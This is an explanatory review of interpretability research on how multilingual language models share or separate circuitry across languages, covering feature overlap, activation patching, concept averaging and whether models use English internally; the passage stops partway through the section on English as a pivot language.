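# Shared and Language-Specific Circuitry in Multilingual Language Models

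## The question, and how a model processes several languages

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts text in many languages with a single set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most large language models are multilingual to some degree, even those trained mainly on English text. They learn by predicting the next piece of text, without labels showing which sentences are translations of each other. Yet the models answer questions, follow grammar and recall facts in dozens of languages. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want to know how one network does this.

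Suppose someone asks a model for the opposite of "small" in English, then puts the same question in French and in Chinese. The answers come back as "large", "grand" and "大". The network may have run one procedure three times or three procedures once each, and the answers look the same either way. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the company behind the Claude models put the alternatives as a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running in parallel, or a cross-lingual core. (Their own trace of the antonym question turned up a shared core that feeds into language-specific output.)

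### Three possible designs

A multilingual model could use one shared procedure for all its languages, with translation at the start and end. To find the opposite of "small", "petit" or "小", the early part of the network would convert the word into a common internal code, the middle would find the opposite, and the end would put the result into the right language. A network could also consist of separate modules, each doing the whole job for its own language.

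A model could also fall between these, with a shared core and language-specific parts that do some of the processing as well as the translating. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same But Different*, studied a case that seems to require this design. English adds an ending to turn "walk" into "walked", while Chinese leaves the verb unchanged, so only English needs a component that supplies the ending.

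Researchers who examine a model's internals should find different things depending on its design. The designs also differ in cross-lingual transfer, the improvement in one language from training in another.

| Design | Overlap inside the model | Effect of damaging a component | Size the model needs | Cross-lingual transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared procedure | Near total in the middle, little at the edges | Damage in the middle hurts every language; damage at an edge may hurt only one | Grows slowly with each added language | Strong between all languages |
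| Separate modules | Little anywhere | Hurts one language, spares the rest | Grows in proportion to the number of languages | None |
| Shared core with additions | High where languages do the same thing, low where they differ | Hurts all languages or mainly one, depending on the part | Somewhere between | Partial, probably stronger between similar languages |

Real results fit these rows imperfectly. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, tested the damage prediction on six models. They zeroed a small set of parameters that mattered across languages (the top 1% by importance), and in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on a standard test text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so this was a total collapse. Zeroing parameters that mattered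 mainly for English, Chinese or French did milder and more selective harm. Cui and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shared core with specialisations. That seems the natural reading, but the collapse shows only that the model needs those parameters. Removing basic machinery required for any text would cause the same collapse, even if that machinery had nothing to do with common meanings.

*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) offers a way to test the size prediction. It defines a multilingual model's effective number of parameters for a language pair as the size a single-pair model would need to match it on that pair. If a billion-parameter translation model does a quarter of its training on English to German, and performs no better on that pair than a 250-million-parameter model trained on it alone, the languages have divided the model's capacity among themselves.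 The paper found roughly this for translation out of English. The effective number of parameters measures performance, so it cannot show where in the network the capacity went.

A fixed-size model can lose quality in each language as it is trained on more languages, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. This loss does not prove that the model has run out of room to represent meanings. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) shows that the number of dimensions an ideal shared space requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages.

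### The parts of the model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, each with a number. "Small", "petit" and "小" have different numbers that don't reflect their shared meaning, so the model has to learn any connection between the words during training.

The model first swaps each token number for a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 2 7B, a mid-sized model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments). The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is the hidden state. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the work of a layer as an addition. If h(i, j) is the hidden state of token i after layer j, then

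h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + f_j( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) ).

Each layer adds to a token's vector, and what it adds depends on that token and the tokens before it. Information that an early layer adds can remain in the vector through the final layer unless a later layer cancels it.

The function f_j contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads move information between positions. In "the opposite of small is", a head can give most of its weight to "small" and copy information from there to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The feed-forward network works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and writes to the hidden state in proportion to the result. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts about 352,000 neurons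 in Llama 2 7B and defines a neuron as active when its value exceeds zero.

In the output step, after the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Language matters again here, because English "large" and French "grand" are separate tokens and the model must give one a higher score.

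A feature is a pattern of activity in a model, usually spread over many neurons, that represents one recognisable thing, such as smallness or French text. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation.

### Patching and entropy

Activation patching means copying an internal activation from one run of a model into another to see how it affects the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves an activation, such as the output of one feed-forward layer. They then run the Colosseum prompt, replace that layer's output with the saved one, and look at the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris". A shift towards "Paris" means the layer carries information about which landmark the sentence names.

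This comparison can't show where the model represents what the prompts share, such as being in English and stating a location. To find where the model represents the language, a researcher can keep the landmark the same and patch in activations from an Italian version of the sentence. Dumas and colleagues used a similar method on word-translation prompts and could change the output language without changing the concept, or the concept without changing the language.

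The method detects only what differs between the chosen prompts, and its results don't cover other kinds of prompt. The direction of copying also matters, because restoring a component's original activation in an altered run tests whether that component is sufficient for the answer, while corrupting it in an intact run tests whether the model needs it. A component can also look much less important than it is because others take over its role. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of a disrupted component's contribution. This complicates the study of multilingual models, since a language-specific component might replace a shared one that a researcher has disabled.

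Language entropy is a simpler, observational measure. It scores how evenly a unit's activity spreads over languages. Tang and colleagues feed the model text in each language, record how often a given neuron is active, and rescale those rates so that they add up to 1. Calling the resulting shares p, the score is

H = −Σ p log p,

with the sum running over the languages. A neuron that fires equally in three languages has shares of 1/3 each, so H = log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. That is the maximum for three languages. Now take a neuron with 90% of its activity in French and 5% each in English and Chinese. Its score is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 log 0.05), about 0.39. A neuron active in one language only scores zero. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, apply the same formula to features and rescale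 it to run from 0 to 1, which would put these examples at 1, 0.36 and 0.

Entropy doesn't measure how active a neuron is overall, because the shares always add up to 1. A neuron that almost never fires can still appear perfectly balanced across languages, or entirely specific to French. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a minimum rate of activity. They draw their language-specific neurons from the 1% with the lowest scores, a rule that will find candidates in any model. The label is justified only if switching the neurons off harms performance in that language and leaves the others mostly unaffected.

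High entropy has the opposite weakness, because a unit might fire in every language simply because it responds to full stops. This is one reason to distinguish a shared representation, in which the same feature stands for smallness in every language, from a shared computation, in which the same components carry out the step from small to large. A model could have only the shared representation, with English parts using the common feature for smallness to produce "large" and French parts using it to produce "grand".

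Components that several languages share can still carry different signals for each language. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits which reuse the same mechanisms across languages also contain language-specific signals. Cui and colleagues point out that neuroscientists face the same difficulty, since many languages engage the same brain regions but those regions may or may not do the same thing for each language.

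Two models can learn the same method without sharing any components. Zhang and colleagues compared an English-only model with a Chinese-only model of the same architecture, on sentences where the model has to pick which of two people received something. The two models had learned nearly the same circuit from entirely different text. A multilingual model could hold two such circuits in separate modules, so showing that it uses similar methods for both languages is weaker evidence of sharing than showing that it uses the same components.

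### Languages as a natural experiment

Whether networks learn general methods or accumulate special cases matters well beyond translation. The question is hard to study in general, partly because nobody can say exactly when two tasks are variants of one task. Languages largely avoid this difficulty because they provide ready-made variants. Finding the opposite of "small" is the same problem in French and in Chinese, though the words look nothing alike. Translations also provide controls. If a feature fires on a paragraph and on its Chinese translation, but not on unrelated Chinese text, it is probably tracking the content.

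Unequal training data and uneven tokenization can both distort the comparison. Most models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others, so an apparent preference for English may only reflect the larger amount of English text. To address this, Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models on five languages and varied the English share from 90% down to 20%. They also balanced the data used to build the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The tokenizer still split many Arabic words into small fragments, and the models used their first few layers to reassemble them.

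Shared words and characters can make a model's processing of different languages look more unified than it is. Tang and colleagues found that roughly a quarter of the neurons they had tied to Chinese and Japanese overlapped, and suspected that the cause was the characters the two writing systems share. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the same entropy score, makes a stronger claim in its title. Script cannot explain all of the overlap between languages, though. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found that the same concepts relied on similar neurons in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, four related languages with different scripts.

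Real differences between languages can also make a model look more divided than it is. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) examined how models match verbs to subjects in 29 languages. The verb changes form with the subject in 24 of them and does not in four, while English changes it only in the third person singular ("she walks"). If a model doesn't use the same machinery for Chinese as for Spanish here, that is not evidence of separate modules, because Chinese verbs don't change with the subject. The texts used for each language can also differ in content. Tang and colleagues drew theirs from Wikipedia editions that are not translations of one another, so a neuron that seems to respond to Vietnamese might respond partly to Vietnamese places and people.

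### Why training might favour one procedure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect reuse. Suppose training can apply a fixed amount P of optimization to a task with N variants that each need their own solution. Any optimization used to tune special-purpose solutions is divided among the N variants. Training could instead use an amount f(x) to build a general method that does x worth of optimization itself whenever a variant comes up. Each variant then receives (P − f(x))/N + x, and the general method accounts for more of that total as N grows. Limited capacity also favors general methods, because a model that cannot store every special case has to compress, and one rule that covers many cases is a compressed form of them. Greater capacity can also help, in the paper's account,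 because a larger model can express more algorithms, which gives training a better chance of finding a general one.

The general method Hubinger and colleagues had in mind was an optimizer, a system that searches possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A procedure that several languages share could instead be a simple association from "small" to "large", which the network stores once instead of three times. Evidence of sharing between languages is therefore relevant to the premise that variety and limited capacity favour reuse, but it doesn't show whether any model contains an optimizer. Languages also fit the compression half of the argument better than the budget half, which assumes that every variant needs a completely distinct solution.

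Riemenschneider and Frank apply the compression idea to languages, arguing that limited capacity should force a model to merge its separate encodings of "house", "casa" and "Haus". If this were the main cause of sharing, smaller models should share more. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, expected this pattern in four models with between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters, but found no significant main effect of size on how well grammatical mechanisms carried over between languages. Anthropic found the opposite trend, with the fraction of features common to several languages over twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that models starting at 87 million parameters keep English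 and Chinese separate, which uses up capacity. Limited capacity therefore does not seem to be enough to produce sharing. These results better fit the other side of the capacity argument, that larger models find the general solution more easily, but the comparisons are few and the models often differ in training data as well as size.

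## Features and concepts shared between languages

Single neurons are hard to use for comparing languages because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to represent several. A neuron that fires on both French and Chinese text may represent a different concept in each. Researchers have therefore tried to separate out the features before comparing languages.

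### Sparse features, transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a hidden state h from a few ingredients, which it picks from a very long list:

a = σ(W h + b)

ĥ = Σ a_f d_f + c

Here d_f is the direction in the model's space that belongs to feature f, and a_f is how active that feature is. The function σ sets weak activities to zero, so only a few terms of the sum remain. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used such a list of about 262,000 features for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google whose hidden states have 2,560 numbers. Roughly 100 to 150 features were active at a time. The rebuilt state differed from the original by 4 to 10% of the original's length, depending on the layer, and a researcher who looks only at features will miss anything in that remainder.

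An autoencoder describes a hidden state without showing what the model does with it. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse features but learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input, so it can take that network's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. Harrasse and colleagues give the equations, here in slightly simplified notation:

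z_ℓ = ReLU(W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

m̂_k = Σ_{ℓ ≤ k} D_{ℓ→k} z_ℓ + c_k

The vector z_ℓ holds the activities of the features that read from layer ℓ, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The matrix D_{ℓ→k} converts those activities into a contribution to layer k, and m̂_k approximates the output of that layer's feed-forward network. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation while penalising the number of active features. Information that the model carries through ten layers can then appear as one feature instead of ten, which keeps the diagrams readable.

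Each diagram is an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and possible outputs, plus "error nodes" that represent whatever the transcoder gets wrong. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. To compute an edge between features, researchers take the vector that the earlier feature writes, carry it forward through the network, and measure how well it matches what the later feature reads. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values, which makes the effects simple to add up. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it and group related nodes by hand. Harrasse and colleagues, for example, keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the final logit.

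In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their transcoder has 30 million features. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. A graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, so they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

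### The antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

One of these cases is the antonym question from the introduction, asked in English, French and Chinese. The French word for opposite, "contraire", is split into several tokens. Early features recombine them and activate features for oppositeness that also respond to equivalent words in other languages. Another group of features responds to small size on "petit". At the last token of the prompt, antonym features become active in the middle layers, followed by features that promote words for "large" in many languages.

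A separate path tracks the language. Features in the first few layers respond to an open quotation mark in a French context, or to the beginning of a French document. They activate later features that make French words more likely, which combine with the "large" features to produce "grand". The English and Chinese graphs have much the same layout, with their own language features in place of the French ones.

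Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation of the antonym of "small" into an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and a language. They tested this division by replacing the features for one part at a time.

| Part replaced | Where its features act | Replacement | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
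| Operand | Early layers, on the word "small" | Features for heat from an English prompt | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, last token | Language features from another language | The antonym of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, yet they produced suitable answers in French and Chinese. If French had its own antonym procedure with its own internal representations, the English synonym features should not have produced suitable French answers.

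To swap the operation, however, Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activity in the synonym prompt, a strength they call unnatural. The swap only began to work at about four times the original activity. That threshold was similar in all three languages, which fits a common mechanism. But at normal activity, the synonym features evidently cannot override all the model's signals for an antonym, some of which presumably lie outside the features the transcoder found.

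The multilingual groups in the three graphs contain 27 features between them. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only ten appear in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active on the Chinese prompt but contribute too little to the Chinese answer to stay in the pruned graph. The languages therefore overlap more in which features are active than in which features drive the answer, although a different pruning threshold would change the count of ten.

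The graph also cannot show how "small" becomes "large", because the antonym features seem to work by changing what attention heads attend to, and the method holds attention fixed. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a concrete weakness of their analysis. The representations going into this step are language-neutral, and the resulting ones largely are, but the graphs do not show that the computation is also shared, with the same heads carrying it out in all three languages. The result is only largely neutral because the "large" features often promote the English word more strongly than the others, which makes English a kind of default output.

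### Overlap on whole paragraphs

One question in three languages cannot show how common shared features are, so Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on a range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they then calculated the intersection over union, which is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either.

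Suppose an English paragraph activates 8 features at some layer and its French translation activates 7, with 5 in common. Together they activate 8 + 7 − 5 = 10 distinct features, so the overlap is 5/10, or 0.5. An unrelated French paragraph serves as the baseline. It also activates 7 features but shares only 2 with the English one, so the overlap is 2/13, or about 0.15.

Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Lindsey and colleagues link this to the outer layers' role in turning tokens into meanings and back, since tokens differ between languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese. Neither pair shares an alphabet, so matching strings of letters can't explain much of the difference. However, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites work in which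 writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script activated a largely different set of language-associated features.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) returned to the paragraph test in *Circuits Updates* and noticed that longer samples scored higher. This could be an artefact, because a feature counts if it fires anywhere in the text, and weak or accidental activations might be more likely to occur in both versions of a long text. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation of the content as the text goes on, in a form that the languages share.

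To separate these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, since sentences do not on average get longer towards the end of a paragraph. The last sentences overlapped more, as the second explanation predicts. For unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more than the last. This may be because opening sentences resemble each other more, whatever their topic, but that would not explain the result for matching paragraphs. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary experiments from a colleague at a lab meeting.

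High overlap also does not establish what the shared features represent. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) audits the features that several models used most consistently across six languages just before giving the answer to a problem. Many fired on the full stop or colon between the reasoning and the answer, and others on the word that introduces the answer, such as "is", "ist" or "es". These features are language-neutral, but they track the layout of a solution and have little to do with its content.

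A feature that is active in several languages may have very little effect on a model's output. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B for features that help a model begin a translation. They used four conditions: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with either. Each model happened to have 22 features that turned up under all four. They then doubled each feature's activity, or set it to zero, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic quality measure.

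Only one feature per model seemed to control translation. In Gemma 2, doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points under the four conditions, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. The effect held when Nguyen and colleagues extended the test to 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language, some of which did not include English. The other 21 features had effects that were small or changed sign between conditions.

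Removing a single feature can understate its importance, because other features may compensate for it. But doubling most of them also had little effect, so redundancy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Groups of features can have clearer effects. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that removing only the multilingual features for concepts such as number and tense reduced a classifier's performance to near chance across languages. The paragraph test does not distinguish features that affect the model's output from those that only activate, so it probably overstates how much computation the languages share.

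### Changing the mix of training languages

All the results on Claude come from finished models, so they cannot show how sharing depends on the training data. Harrasse and colleagues varied that data in the models mentioned earlier, with English shares from 90% to 20%. Four of these have twelve layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on web text in which German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the remainder equally. A fifth twelve-layer model was trained on equal parts of those four languages, without English. They also trained four smaller models, with four layers and about 68 million parameters, on simple stories translated into all five languages.

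Harrasse and colleagues trained the transcoders on activations sampled evenly from the languages, which removes one possible bias. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that feature lists built from English text alone are dominated by what is common in English and can lose both cross-lingual patterns and the features of rarer languages. Harrasse and colleagues then averaged the language entropy of the features in each layer, giving more weight to features that fire often.

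In the twelve-layer models, entropy was fairly low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. This pattern held for every share of English in the training data, including none, where entropy peaked at layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, showed the same pattern. Middle layers can therefore share features across languages without a dominant language or any English in the training data.

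Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a fundamental architectural property. That seems too strong, because their four-layer models lacked the pattern and had similar entropy at every layer. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to appear. Their small models also learned from different text and had far fewer parameters, so the experiment does not show that depth is the reason. Still, four layers plausibly leave little room for separate input, middle and output stages.

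The training mix affected which languages shared features. As the proportion of English in training grew, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages' features overlapped more with each other, at about 89%. The circuits for predicting determiners, such as "a" in English or "une" in French, were largely language-specific. Languages use determiners differently, and Chinese has no articles, so a shared procedure would be less useful for determiners than for "small" and "large".

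The models relied on a small set of late features to produce the right language, and these features fire on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their own language. Harrasse and colleagues traced the activity of these features back to early features and to the tokens themselves, so language information seems to pass from the input to the last layers alongside the content. When they switched off one language's late features and added another's, the correct word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, but it usually did not reach first place unless they changed more features or tuned the strength of the intervention.

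This differs slightly from the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which early features at the open quotation mark set the language. Harrasse and colleagues also found such early features, but only in particular contexts like that one. The language path in the antonym circuit may therefore depend partly on the form of the prompt.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

Feature methods depend on how well the transcoder or autoencoder captures the model. Dumas and colleagues avoided this dependence by copying whole hidden states. They worked mainly on Llama 2 7B, with prompts that give five example translations and then a word to translate.

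In one pair of runs, the source prompt asks the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues copied the hidden state of the last token from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time. When they did this at any layer up to 11, the model still answered "柠檬", Chinese for lemon. At layers 12 to 16, it tended to answer "limone", Italian for lemon. From layer 17 on, it answered "libro", Italian for book.

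The middle result shows that the last token's hidden state at those layers already holds the output language but not yet the concept. Copying it therefore changes the output language to Italian but leaves the concept, lemon, unchanged. The order in which the two appear seems to depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse in a study of how models recall facts.

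Dumas and colleagues had to copy hidden states at a different position to change the concept without changing the language. They copied those of the last token of the word being translated, from some layer onwards, and the model then gave the Chinese word for "book". This worked when the copying started at any layer from 0 to 15. After that, information from the original word has already reached the prompt's last token, so replacing the word's hidden states no longer changes the concept.

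Two explanations fit these results. The model might represent a concept the same way in every language and then put it into words. Or it might have separate German and Italian concepts of a book, and have learned to convert between them. For ten languages, the second design would need 90 converters, one for each ordered pair, while the first would need only ten ways of putting a concept into words.

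To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for one concept over five source prompts with different language pairs. If each state is roughly the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_i, the average over k prompts is

z_C + (1/k) Σ z_i.

Dumas and colleagues found that translation improved when they averaged a model's representations of a concept across source prompts in different languages. The probability of the right Chinese word rose above its level with a single source prompt, whereas averaging over different prompts in the same language pair brought no such gain. They compare the effect to a majority vote among languages. The result suggests that averaging preserves the concept while blurring the languages together. If concept and language were entangled, the average would mix incompatible concepts, and translation should get worse.

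The model could also define an averaged concept in words. When Dumas and colleagues inserted the average into a prompt asking for dictionary definitions, the model's definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer. Averaging also improved translation in the other models they tried, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The tests cover only simple nouns for things that can be drawn, and the researchers leave open whether concepts and languages are entangled in subtler ways. The success of averaging shows that the languages share a large component of each concept, but a smaller language-specific component could also exist.

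Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the concept patching on EuroLLM-1.7B, a model built for European languages, using 398 concepts where earlier work had used about 100. They also checked the complete output word, whereas Dumas and colleagues had checked only its first token. Averaged concepts again matched or beat ordinary translation for most language pairs, but a review of the outputs by native speakers showed that some of the gains had little to do with better translation.

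The French word "avocat" means both lawyer and avocado, and the unpatched model sometimes chose "avocado" where the test expected "attorney". Averaging over languages favours "attorney" because most languages have separate words for the two. Averaging also stopped the model from copying words that look the same in both languages, such as French "tour", which means "tower" in the test. Körner and colleagues interpret these effects as changes in behaviour. These changes make the size of the improvement a poor measure of how good the shared representation is, but they do not undermine the case for a shared concept, since averaging can only favour the lawyer meaning if the model represents it similarly across languages.

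The benefit was largest when the output language was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, in line with their shares of the training data. For rare French and Spanish words, the averaged concept produced more errors than ordinary translation. Most of these experiments use common nouns in well-represented languages, where sharing is probably strongest.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

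In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) extend the idea of shared middle layers to code, arithmetic, images and sound. The name comes from neuroscience, where one theory holds that a region of the brain's temporal lobe integrates meanings from separate areas, such as those for vision and hearing. The hypothesis is that a language model's middle layers provide a similar common space for every type of input.

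The hypothesis predicts that a sentence's hidden state should be closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence in the other language. If M(x) is the hidden state for an input x, and u is unrelated to w:

sim( M(w_English), M(w_Chinese) ) > sim( M(w_English), M(u_Chinese) )

Wu and colleagues tested this on 5,260 professionally translated English and Chinese sentences. They used Llama 2 and Llama 3, trained mostly on English; Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese; and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. The prediction held in all four models, most clearly in the middle layers. In the models with a dominant language, the logit lens also tended to show words of that language in the middle layers, even when the text was in another language. However, similarity scores have flaws, and they cannot show that a model uses the similarity for anything.

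Interventions provide better evidence that the models use the common space. Wu and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the hidden states of Llama 3 as it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The continuations became more positive, or more negative when the researchers subtracted the difference instead. The English words steered sentiment about as well as "Bueno" and "Malo" or their Chinese counterparts, with little loss of fluency.

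The arithmetic test is more demanding than the sentiment test, since a vague push towards pleasantness might work in any language. Given an equation such as "4=1+", the model would normally write "3". Wu and colleagues shifted the hidden state in the direction that separates the English words "two" and "three", so that the model wrote "2" instead. In up to about 90% of cases, it then added "+1", which makes the equation correct again. The shift derived from English words had therefore changed a quantity that the model used in its later calculation, even though the equation contained no English. In up to 67% of cases, a similar shift based on the words "start" and "end" made Llama 2 call Python's "range" function with two arguments instead of one.

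Code may share less with ordinary language than mathematics does. *Beyond Language* (2026) describes copying the last token's hidden state from English prose into prompts that express the same thing as mathematical notation or as code, in five models. Averaged over layers, the models kept 65 to 73% of their ten most likely next tokens with mathematics, but only 16 to 22% with code. The mathematics figure may overstate how much is shared. The score was highest when the copying took place in early layers, which leaves the model many later layers to recover the original information from the other tokens. Copies that barely affect the output would also score well.

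### Newer and larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2022 and 2024, apart from the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained themselves. Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than two years old, and Llama 2, used in much of the patching work, is older still. Follow-up work in 2026 has used newer models, but not larger ones.

In experiments published in November 2026, Qian and Scherrer tested Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. They then copied the last token's hidden state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they also copied states from the good translation of a different sentence. If both copies have the same effect, the effect cannot come from the content of the sentence.

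In Gemma, copying a state at layers 15 and 16 of 34 could switch the output to English, and a state from the wrong sentence worked just as well. Content began to matter at layer 17. When both directions ended in English, the state from the right sentence improved the translation slightly, and the state from the wrong one made it worse. Language also came before content in the other two models, with content arriving between 44 and 59% of the way through the layers. Shared content is therefore in the middle of newer models too.

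A reading-comprehension test produced a much larger jump. Qian and Scherrer selected multiple-choice questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied the hidden state from the correct run into the run in the weaker language. Accuracy in the weaker language was 22% with the copy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copies from other questions left it near chance. However, the answers are letters from A to D, which are the same in every language, so the copied state could contain the chosen letter and nothing about the passage. The translation results are therefore better evidence of shared meaning, even though the effect was smaller.

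Some details conflict with earlier findings. Dumas and colleagues found that Llama 2 selected Italian before it selected the concept. In Gemma 3, the switch to English came before the content, but the choice of a specific non-English language mostly came much later, around layers 22 to 24, and many attempts to change that choice failed. Differences between the tasks may partly explain this. Dumas and colleagues' task required only one word, while a model writing a whole sentence can use the prompt again at each new token to recover the intended language.

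Sparse features also left out a signal that whole hidden states contained. At the layer where copying hidden states made 76 to 97% of Gemma's outputs English, Qian and Scherrer tried adding and removing the relevant features instead. At most 5% of the outputs were in English, the same as with no intervention. This held for two sizes of feature list and at four times the normal strength. The method also failed on Qwen, but that failure is harder to interpret because Qwen's autoencoder reconstructed hidden states less accurately. Lindsey and colleagues changed the language in Claude through features, so the weakness is not universal, but a graph made of features can leave out something the model depends on.

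Two comparisons suggest that larger models share more features between languages, but each involves only two models. The first is between Claude 3.5 Haiku and its smaller relative. For the second, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses the same ratio as the paragraph test to measure how far the features that respond to toxic text coincide across languages in two Alibaba models. The overlap was somewhat greater in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B, and it was greatest between related languages, especially European ones. The largest model discussed here whose size is public is Llama 2 70B, from 2023, and Qian and Scherrer note that larger models and models trained to follow instructions still need to be tested.

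## Whether the shared representation is English

The middle layers of multilingual models represent much of a text's content in a form that several languages share. That form could be neutral between languages, or it could be English, in which case the model would convert French or Chinese input into English, process it there and convert the result back. Researchers call a language used this way an internal pivot. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 Estonian news report that describes the machine as thinking in English and translating into Estonian at the last moment.

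A model that processes other languages through English might carry English vocabulary, grammar, metaphors and perhaps attitudes into them. If models do not work this way, researchers need another explanation for how a model trained almost entirely on English does so well in languages it has rarely seen.

### Reading hidden states as words

Nobody can tell by looking at a hidden state which language it is in, if any. The usual tool for this is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply the model's output step early:

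P_j(t) = exp(u_t · h_j) / Σ_s exp(u_s · h_j)

Here h_j is the hidden state after layer j, rescaled as the model normally does before its output step. The vector u_t is the row of the output matrix for token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the word the model would produce if it stopped at layer j.

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur". The model correctly answered "花". The logit lens gave "flower" in the middle layers, although the prompt contained no English.

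To measure this, they needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. Many tokens occur in several languages, such as "an" in English, French and German. They therefore searched Llama 2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, and found 139. They also prepared lists of German, French and Russian words, leaving out any that begin with the same token as their English equivalent.

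The words appeared in three tasks. The translation task worked like the "fleur" example. In the repetition task, the model had to repeat a word in the same language. In the cloze task, it had to fill in a missing word, such as "flower" in a sentence about something that grows in gardens and is often given as a gift. English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese only 0.13%, which still amounts to 2.6 billion tokens.

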